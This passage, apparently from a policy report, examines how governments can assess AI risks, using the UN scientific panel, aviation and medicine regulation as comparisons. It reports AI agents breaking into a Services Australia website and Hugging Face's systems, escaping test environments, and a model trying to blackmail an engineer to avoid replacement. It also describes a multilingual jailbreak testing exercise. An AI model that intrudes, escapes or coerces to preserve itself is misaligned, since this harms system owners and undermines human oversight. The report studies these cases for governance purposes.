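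OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. A regulator deciding whether to let the company continue would need those answers most. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, but METR could say whether it considered anything missing to be important. METR reported that nothing was, except where noted.

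METR takes no payment for such work, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its staff also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An IAEA inspector has less reason to worry about this, because a state that has signed a safeguards agreement cannot lawfully refuse all inspections after a critical report. In July METR had asked companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

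### Australia learns from an email

The Australian government depended even more heavily on OpenAI's account. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and obtained some non-public data. Services Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it.

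Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff there found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

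So 83 days passed before anyone told the government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. A rule like California's, which sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, would have brought the email forward by about two weeks. To record the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better. The next nine days of delay were on Australia's side, and a single well-known contact point for AI incidents might have prevented most of that delay.

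According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Services Australia was able to test its own website for the weakness, but to check OpenAI's finding it needed logs of what the agent had done, either from its own servers or from OpenAI, which offered to provide supporting evidence. Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the wait of nearly three months. His government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

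### The case for relying on companies

The Medicare case also supports self-reporting. OpenAI found the breach by searching more data than any visiting inspector could have covered, and Australia might otherwise never have learned of it. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, and a regulator that tried to replace their monitoring would need staff and computers on a similar scale.

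Secrecy can also serve a good purpose. If a company publishes a weakness in widely used software before anyone has repaired it, criminals will exploit it. In July OpenAI followed normal practice by privately telling the software's maker about one of the weaknesses its agents had found. The risk of exploitation is a good reason to keep technical details from the public for a while, but a much weaker reason to keep the existence of an incident from the government whose website an agent has entered.

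Companies have also published findings that embarrass them. In 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in an artificial scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described another model's escape from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These admissions deserve some weight because they seem to hurt the companies that made them.

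How much these disclosures hurt OpenAI is debatable. The Next Web relays *Business Insider* journalist Pranav Dixit's cynical view that OpenAI could advertise how frighteningly capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Silence about the July attack would also have been risky, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found traces of OpenAI's systems. The Medicare disclosure is better evidence of good faith, since Australia had apparently noticed nothing.

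Companies that have reported no escapes are harder to assess. In late July KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers had revealed nothing similar, and that this did not mean nothing had happened. Some may have better controls, while others may have searched their records less thoroughly than OpenAI did, or found something and kept it private. A government that judged companies' safety by the number of incidents they admitted could easily rate the least careful one as the safest.

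Punishing incidents can make companies' safety reports less informative. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The attorney general described the hack as one of "80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state may well be right that the company was careless. But if disclosing incidents leads to lawsuits and staying silent does not, the next company has a reason to look less closely. A regulator can reduce that danger by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by finding some incidents independently.

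In September, California passed laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws, while a software industry association warned that they would fragment standards. The same month, the governor ordered new safety rules, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. By November the state was planning mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A registered auditor may still depend on the company for records and fees, so the value of an audit will depend heavily on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor has a right to see.

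Employees are another possible check, because they see the same evidence as their managers and some would want the public to know about a false report. California's law protects those who report catastrophic risks. Employees can also help outside investigators understand a company's records. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data it supplied. A law could give regulators the right to such conversations, which METR had to request.

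## Can scientific panels on AI supply the missing judgement?

A ministry without AI specialists could read everything that OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published about the July attack and still not know what to conclude. Two groups of scientists now interpret such evidence for governments: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the larger team that writes the International AI Safety Report. Both can publish their text without government approval, but they cannot order a company to hand over data.

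### How the two groups work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution that governments adopted without a vote, sets the rules for the UN panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people for their expertise in AI and related fields, taking account of region and gender. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, for terms that run until February 2029. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against.

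Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, but they may still share their government's outlook. One member, Song Haitao, heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. In July he told governments that developing countries lacked the ability to assess and audit AI, and that China was helping them through the UN, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). The reporters work for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which had its own reason to pick out that remark. One member's loyalties matter less, though, in a text that needs broad agreement among 40 people.

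Under the resolution, the panel is to synthesise existing research in one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees fit. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. It also has to leave out military uses of AI. These are hard to separate from civilian uses, because a model that can find a weakness in software is useful both to a company repairing the software and to an army attacking it. A government that wants to know about military uses has to rely on its own analysts or an ally's.

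The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held in 2023. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, comments on the drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The reviewers included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who can correct mistakes about their own models but also care how the report describes them. Like the UN panel, the writers make no policy recommendations.

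Governments choose the people who write for the UN panel, but for the Safety Report they choose only people who advise the writers. The two groups also overlap, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

### Whose evidence the panel used

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel had run no tests of its own, and the report cites varied sources.

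| Finding | Main source |
|---|---|
| An AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Anthropic, which built the model |
| Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox and used Anthropic's model |
| The best score on an exam designed to be very hard for AI rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers |
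| The best models answer about 95% of a set of PhD-level science questions | Epoch AI, a research group |
| AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages | Academic research, some of it by a panel member |
| Assurance that models are safe depends largely on developers' goodwill | The International AI Safety Report |

Some of the company evidence is fairly easy to trust. OpenBSD's programmers can confirm whether a flaw in their own software is real, so Anthropic would gain little by inventing one. The exam scores come from organisations that can query the models themselves. But no outsider can tell from this evidence whether a company has disclosed all its safety tests, and a panel that depends on published research has no more access than its readers.

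The panel cites the Safety Report for the last finding in the table, the warning about goodwill, and again for the "evidence dilemma". Bengio led the work on both the panel's document and the Safety Report. The warning may well be right, but a delegate who reads it in both places should count it once, just as a biosafety officer should not treat thirty approvals based on the same company's file as thirty independent findings.

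The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly added judgement about which studies to believe and how widely their findings apply. It warned, for example, that most economic evidence comes from rich countries and large firms, so policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also listed questions it could not answer confidently. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. It also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work. A company has no particular reason to publish such a list, and officials could use it to tell gaps in knowledge from answers that someone is withholding.

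The members held their first meeting in March. At the launch, Ressa said they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' machine transcript. The haste shows in places. For example, the executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter says roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and refers to the United States. The slip is harmless, but comparing the two passages could have caught it. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out, whereas the IPCC consults them before it publishes. The panel also has no fixed scale of confidence like the IPCC's, so officials cannot easily tell which findings are firm and which are tentative.

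### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. This was two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack and less than four weeks after METR published its investigation. The brief lists its sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. METR had worked from records that OpenAI supplied, so much of what the panel knew about the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI, directly or through METR. Only Hugging Face had evidence from computers that OpenAI did not control.

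The panel said that three conditions researchers had long warned about came together: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, it was able to pursue that goal, and its environment let it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether.

The panel also addressed whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, a question that METR's agreement with the company had left out. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel could reach that view without secret records because the published ones already showed that staff had let a test continue after a security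 alert. It also had no investigators working at OpenAI's invitation, so it did not risk losing access by criticising the company.

A government with no engineers could probably have worked out on its own that OpenAI's security was poor. Deciding whether the agents' behaviour was a freak result or part of a pattern known from other research would have been much harder. The brief is most useful on that question, and critics have attacked it on the same point.

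### Did the panel blame the model for the company's failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel presented a familiar failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules, the agents will logically take harmful shortcuts. They want governments to hold the company liable, which governments can do without settling disputed predictions of catastrophe.

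They also object to the brief's language. The panel wrote in one passage that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that an AI model's text reflects its training data and the input it receives, so nobody should read it as a record of intentions. The panel had tried to forestall this objection by explaining in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, did not imply a humanlike mind, and described behaviour that followed from deliberate corporate choices about training and access. The critics answer that the panel did not keep to this elsewhere in the brief.

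They have a fair case about the language. The intrusion left traces on Hugging Face's computers, so the evidence that agents broke in does not depend on how anyone interprets the agents' messages. The claim that they did it willingly, for the sake of the group, depends almost entirely on those messages, so officials can rely on it with much less confidence. Fortune (2026) discussed a podcaster who had called the groups of agents "civilizations". It accepted that such words can draw attention away from OpenAI, but said they helped people without technical training grasp what had happened. Such words may also give those people the wrong idea of what to fix.

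The larger charge is less convincing, because explaining what went wrong inside a machine does not excuse its owner. If a boiler explodes, an engineer can explain why the steel cracked, and a court can still find that the factory should have replaced the boiler. The panel's account could help a prosecutor. California has called the attack entirely foreseeable, and OpenAI will find this harder to deny if scientists had been warning of these conditions for years. The panel did discuss liability in the brief, though it stressed the difficulties, such as establishing what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

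The critics could also have pointed out that, if OpenAI neglected basic security, the attack is weak evidence of how the same agents would have fared against good security. The panel's gravest concern, that future agents may understand safeguards and plan around them, therefore rests mainly on other research and on reasoning about more capable systems. A delegate could accept the panel's account of what happened in July and still ask for separate evidence for this concern.

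### Does the panel's definition of AI hide the people who build it?

A similar complaint had followed the July report. Salvaggio (2026) compared the report's definition of AI with earlier ones in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people have designed to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording and get into the habit of treating AI as something nobody made.

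Governments do copy definitions, as the European Union largely did with the OECD's. But a law can define a product without mentioning its maker and still regulate the maker. A traffic law may define a car as a vehicle with an engine and four wheels, and another clause can require the manufacturer to recall it. The AI Act similarly defines an AI system separately from the provider responsible for it. The old OECD wording would also have been a poor fit for the July attack, since no person at OpenAI had given the agents the objective of finding out how the test was scored.

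The rest of the report also makes the role of developers clear. The panel found that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm in systems built to influence people, which he regards as inconsistent with the definition. The panel could easily have mentioned developers in the definition, but a government that read past page 11 would be unlikely to conclude that AI has none.

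### Who pays for the panel?

The third objection concerns money. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation. Four days earlier, in the press release for the brief, the panel had stated that its UN secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. That rules out interference by the UN but does not address the panel's ties to donors.

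The panel needs donors because the Assembly gave it hardly any money. In the resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. In the July report, the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, and said the panel could not have done its work without them.

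A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but the published texts contain little that an investor in OpenAI would have asked for. The panel pointed out the reliance on developers' goodwill and criticised OpenAI's security. Yet Salvaggio and others argue that frightening warnings advertise how powerful a company's products are, in which case an investor might welcome them. In economic models of advice, the listener knows which way the adviser leans. Officials lack that knowledge here, so they would struggle to correct for the donors' interests even if they were sure that donors had influenced the text. Influence over what the panel chose to study would be even harder to detect. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's structure is opaque and question why it picked an incident involving AI agents for its first brief.

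The panel could help officials who cannot judge the science by publishing its members' conflict-of-interest disclosures and the names of those who drafted each passage. Officials could then check whether the drafters had a stake in the passage. The resolution requires the panel's funders to be public. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. It also does not bar people with ties to AI companies from serving.

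### What governments did with the findings

Five days after the launch, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Assembly had created alongside the panel. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Small ministries had little time to study the dense report before the meeting. The panel's website offers an executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

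At the launch, Guterres had urged governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Dialogue could discuss the findings but had no power to adopt rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. They did not agree on what to implement. EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

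The most common theme was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. That is a reasonable priority for countries that have neither, and the panel had documented the inequality in detail. It is also easier for nearly 170 governments to agree that everyone should have more of something than to agree on a limit. They all had the panel's findings on dangerous models to work from, but they did not reach a shared position on them.

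The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the protection of children stood out among the summary's recurring themes. The Center, part of New York University, says that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

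### Speed, candour and commitment

The panel's co-chairs defend the split between science and politics. At the launch, a reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to test AI models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that people who had seen the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and politics apart.

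The panel gained speed. It assessed the July attack in two months, while governments have gone much longer without agreeing on when the IPCC should publish its next reports. It probably gained candour too. If delegates had needed to approve the September brief line by line, the United States could have objected to the sentence about an American company's poor security. Governments meeting in Berlin cut whole figures from a climate summary over less direct criticism.

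But scientists can soften a text even when governments play no part. Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because a finding had to be acceptable to people from 37 countries and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. This makes the warnings that survived more credible, but a danger the members disagreed about may be missing or understated, as future ice-sheet loss was in the IPCC's 2007 projections.

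The drawback of this freedom is that no government has approved the panel's findings. A small country can remind Saudi Arabia that it approved a sentence in an IPCC summary, but it has no such approval to cite when dealing with the United States or China on AI. Approval binds governments only loosely, as the American response to the IPCC's 1.5°C report showed, so its absence matters less than it might seem. Still, an approved sentence is most valuable to countries that have no experts of their own to make their case.

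Governments have a chance to recover some of that commitment when the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The resolution instructs the next co-chairs to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for the meeting. Governments could use the meeting to endorse particular findings the panel has already published. A state could refuse to endorse a finding it disliked, but its refusal would be public and it could not remove the finding from the report. The likely weakness is that governments would choose the least demanding findings, such as those on access and child safety.

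Governments that cannot edit the panel's findings could still exert cruder control by letting its mandate lapse or by no longer contributing money. The Assembly may decide whether to keep the panel when it reviews the panel in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end.

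## Can countries without evaluators borrow or build the capacity?

The scientists on the UN panel review other people's tests but run none of their own. If Kenya wants to know whether a new AI model will help fraudsters write convincing messages in Kiswahili, somebody has to test the model. A government can use a foreign regulator's findings or train its own people to do the testing. Countries have decades of experience doing both for medicines, aircraft and nuclear material.

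### How unequal is the capacity?

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warned in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were absent from major discussions on AI governance. Those countries had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit, while the G7 countries had joined all seven. The figure no longer shows which countries take part, since nearly 170 states came to Geneva in July 2026, and it never measured whether participants could follow the technical discussion.

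Computing power is even more concentrated. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and a ministry can rent what it needs. But only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips AI needs, according to a count by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Evaluators in other countries have to rent from abroad, on terms the supplier can change.

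Governments have found it easier to set up offices than to staff them with evaluators. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with AI risks. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The assessment relied on public documents and its sample was not random, so the figures are weak evidence about the other 170 or so countries, most of which are probably less prepared.

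Ten governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but are not members. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

Even among members, resources differ widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, which is about a twelfth of Britain's spending per year. Australia set aside A$29.9 million to start its institute, and Congress gave the American institute $10 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on law and policy instead of testing.

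### Borrowing a decision about a medicine

Regulatory reliance means one authority bases its decision on another's evaluation. It is common in medicine because few countries can do all the regulatory work themselves. WHO has estimated that only about 30% of national medicines regulators work as they should. Under WHO's guidance, an authority that relies on another's evaluation is still responsible for its own decision.

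WHO also evaluates some products itself, through a programme called prequalification. A manufacturer submits its data on a product, such as an HIV medicine. Assessors, many on loan from national regulators, study the file, and inspectors visit the factory and the laboratories that ran the trials. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list that UN agencies and other large buyers use. A national regulator can then ask for WHO's confidential assessment and inspection reports. It aims to decide whether to approve the product within 90 days of receiving the reports and the company's application.

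Countries could save a great deal of time by sharing reviews. Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2016 that new medicines and vaccines typically took four to seven years to get from their first regulatory submission to final approval in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because several regulators reviewed the same file in turn. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began working together in 2013. Their joint reviews took a median of about nine months to reach a recommendation, though each country then had to make its own decision.

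The evidence on quality is also encouraging. A team led by Roger Bate tested more than 2,600 samples of essential medicines and reported in 2012 that about 1% of those approved by a leading national regulator failed basic checks, compared with 7% of those approved only by WHO and 13% of those with neither approval. Careful manufacturers are more likely to seek approval, so the approvals probably account for only part of the difference. Still, a buyer who knew no chemistry could have used the approvals to avoid many bad medicines.

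Prequalification works partly because inspectors check how the data in a manufacturer's file were produced. In 2004 WHO removed several Indian HIV medicines from its list after inspecting the contract laboratories that had compared them with the original brands. The inspectors could not rely on the laboratories' data, but someone who read only the file would have had little reason to doubt them.

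WHO now also assesses the regulators whose decisions other countries rely on. Medicine buyers used to trust a group of "stringent" regulators, defined largely by membership of an international body that rich countries had founded. In 2022 WHO began replacing this group with a list of authorities whose performance it has assessed, and the first three, listed in 2023, were those of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. Less advanced regulators can use the same assessment to see what they lack. In 2018 Tanzania's regulator became the first in Africa to reach the level WHO calls stable and well-functioning, and several others have followed.

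Relying on another country's regulator is dangerous when that regulator never evaluated the product. In 2022 WHO linked four Indian-made cough syrups to the deaths of dozens of children in the Gambia. India's government said that the manufacturer was licensed to make them for export only, and that importing countries usually tested such products. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. Each country had a reason to think the other was responsible for checking the syrups. India later said that its own samples were clean, while WHO stood by its finding of toxic contamination. A country that relies on a foreign regulator therefore needs to ask whether that regulator tested this exact product and allows its use at home.

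### The mistake that other regulators imported

At a panel in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aircraft. She said that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but a country with a busy airport has to care how safely they build planes (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Countries like Singapore mostly depend on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how that can fail.

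The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let selected Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf, because the company has far more engineers. Boeing divided the work of showing that the 737 MAX met the rules into certification plans. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans to the company.

The MAX had large engines that could make its nose rise too easily in some conditions, so Boeing added software (MCAS) that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing first designed it to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual believing it was weaker and would rarely operate. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and begin to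 correct it within about four seconds.

The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and other authorities did not repeat its whole evaluation. The EU's aviation agency examined selected features and otherwise accepted the American findings, as expected under its agreement with the United States. Many smaller countries did less. Brazil's regulator examined the differences from the older 737 closely enough to require that pilots learn about MCAS, but it did not discover how dangerous the system was.

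In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, while the FAA was still telling other countries that the aircraft was airworthy. The EU followed a day later and the United States the day after that. The accident rate alone was enough to alarm a government that did not understand MCAS. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. If a modern airliner has a fatal accident about once in five million flights, that many flights should produce 0.1 accidents on average, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. A civil servant could have worked that out, but only after two crashes.

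Regulators also changed how they relied on others' evaluations. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The EU's agency approved it two months later, after reviewing the design and making its own test flights. Like Canada, it added its own conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial MAX flights until January 2023. The US Congress passed a law tightening the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees.

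Countries without aircraft engineers benefited from this independence because they could now compare several regulators' decisions. In 2017, dozens of approvals had largely relied on the FAA's approval, which relied on Boeing's own assessment. Regulators that relied on the FAA had benefited from its expertise, but they had also missed what Boeing had changed because the FAA did not know about it.

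### Checking the overseer instead of the aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, does not certify aircraft. Since 1999 it has audited states' ability to oversee aviation. Its auditors ask hundreds of questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and handling of known problems, and examine the evidence for the answers. They then calculate a score:

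effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state that answered 420 of 600 questions satisfactorily would score 70%, close to the world average. ICAO publishes the scores, so a transport ministry with no engineers can see how well another country supervises its airlines.

A poor audit result can have serious consequences even though ICAO cannot fine anyone. In 2015 ICAO publicly red-flagged Thailand after auditors found too few qualified inspectors and weak checks on airlines. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand created a new regulator and brought in British experts to help recheck its airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in 2017. Other governments could act on what the audit found, and losing flights gave Thailand a reason to pay for inspectors.

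The score is a much weaker guide to any particular aircraft. The United States scored well above the average, and auditors who confirmed that the FAA had rules on delegation would not have learned that Boeing had quadrupled the power of MCAS. The score also weights every question equally, so a missing form could count as much as a missing inspector. Some proposals would have an international body certify countries' AI oversight in a similar way.

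### Training people and keeping them

A country that relies on outside evaluators still needs some local experts who know enough to choose those evaluators and question their findings. The IAEA has tried for decades to develop such experts. It runs courses and a traineeship for young professionals from developing countries, provides software for nuclear reports, and sends advisory missions to states that ask for them.

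Mayhew's *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* reports on interviews with officials from 17 states that had recently strengthened their safeguards arrangements. Sometimes a little information was enough. Cameroon did not know how to replace its outdated small quantities protocol until it received a letter from the IAEA's Director General and an explanation at the General Conference, and it made the change in 2019. Benin brought its safeguards agreement into force and established a regulator because it wanted radiotherapy for cancer patients. The project covered only states that had acted, so its findings can show how help worked but not how often it failed.

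The officials also described practical obstacles that a better syllabus would not remove. A small office in Saint Lucia struggled to release anyone for even a few days to attend a course in Vienna. Some trainees had to travel to another country just to apply for a visa. Sri Lanka was drafting the law it needed for an Additional Protocol when the legal expert responsible resigned and emigrated in 2019. Money was short, the pandemic followed, and the government had not replaced the expert by the time of the interviews.

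Small offices are particularly vulnerable to such departures. Suppose a donor trains ten specialists and a quarter of those remaining leave each year. After five years,

10 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 2.4

are left. To keep ten, the ministry would have to train two or three replacements every year, long after most donors' projects have ended. AI specialists may leave faster still, because companies can offer them far more money.

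The wider record of donor-funded expertise is mixed. Elliot Berg's *Rethinking Technical Cooperation*, a 1993 study for the UN Development Programme, concluded that sending foreign experts to work beside local counterparts often got immediate tasks done but did poorly at building lasting capacity. Training seems to last better when people learn by doing work their own government needs. In the field epidemiology programmes that the American CDC supports, trainees investigate real outbreaks for their health ministries. The CDC, assessing its own programme, has reported that about 80% of graduates stay in public health in their own countries.

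A rich country can hire foreign experts while it trains its own. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear power industry when it created its regulator in 2009, so it hired William Travers, formerly a senior American nuclear official, to lead it and recruited other foreigners. By the time the country's first power reactor started in 2020, most of the regulator's staff were Emirati. Benin could do the same only if someone else paid for it for perhaps a decade, which is much longer than the biosafety courses described earlier lasted.

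### What the AI institutes have tested together

The AI network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a small trial in November 2024. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described it as a "proof-of-concept".

The second, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, some of them requests for help with crimes or attempts to trick the model. Singapore tested two models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but results in every language were within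 about 10 to 15% of those in English. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes warned the user but still gave partial harmful instructions.

The third test covered AI agents and had two parts. Britain led the work on hacking, and Singapore led that on fraud and leaks of private information. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The agents used imitation tools, so nobody could lose real money, but this also made the tests less realistic.

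Both reports stress that the main aim was to improve methods, not to rate models. The two models in the language test were open-weight, so anyone could have downloaded them. Working together let the institutes share languages and staff, but it did not give them access to any company's unreleased model.

Taking part does not necessarily teach a country to run a test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each institute did in the three exercises. Those that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from checking answers to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. The researchers note that this does not establish whether it could have done so. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also examined, teams that designed a test without controlling the computers, funding or model access never achieved more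 than partial independence. Twelve projects are too few to prove a general rule, but this pattern would be expected if a supplier can end the work at any time.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started to write down what its members know. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) guides outside evaluators through choosing an existing test, running it and finding errors. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also does not explain how to interpret the results, which is what a delegate most needs. A companion piece by France's institute is more useful to a poor ministry. According to the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French piece advises evaluators to settle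 first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to start with light tests.

### Money spent and money promised

Many offers of help with AI are still plans.

| Help | Status in late 2026 | What it offers a country without evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, Britain's testing software | In use | Free software, but no computers or access to closed models |
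| Joint tests by the network | Three published | Methods and results; a role in the work for members only |
| EU AI Office | Operating, with legal powers | Shared evaluators for the EU's 27 members |
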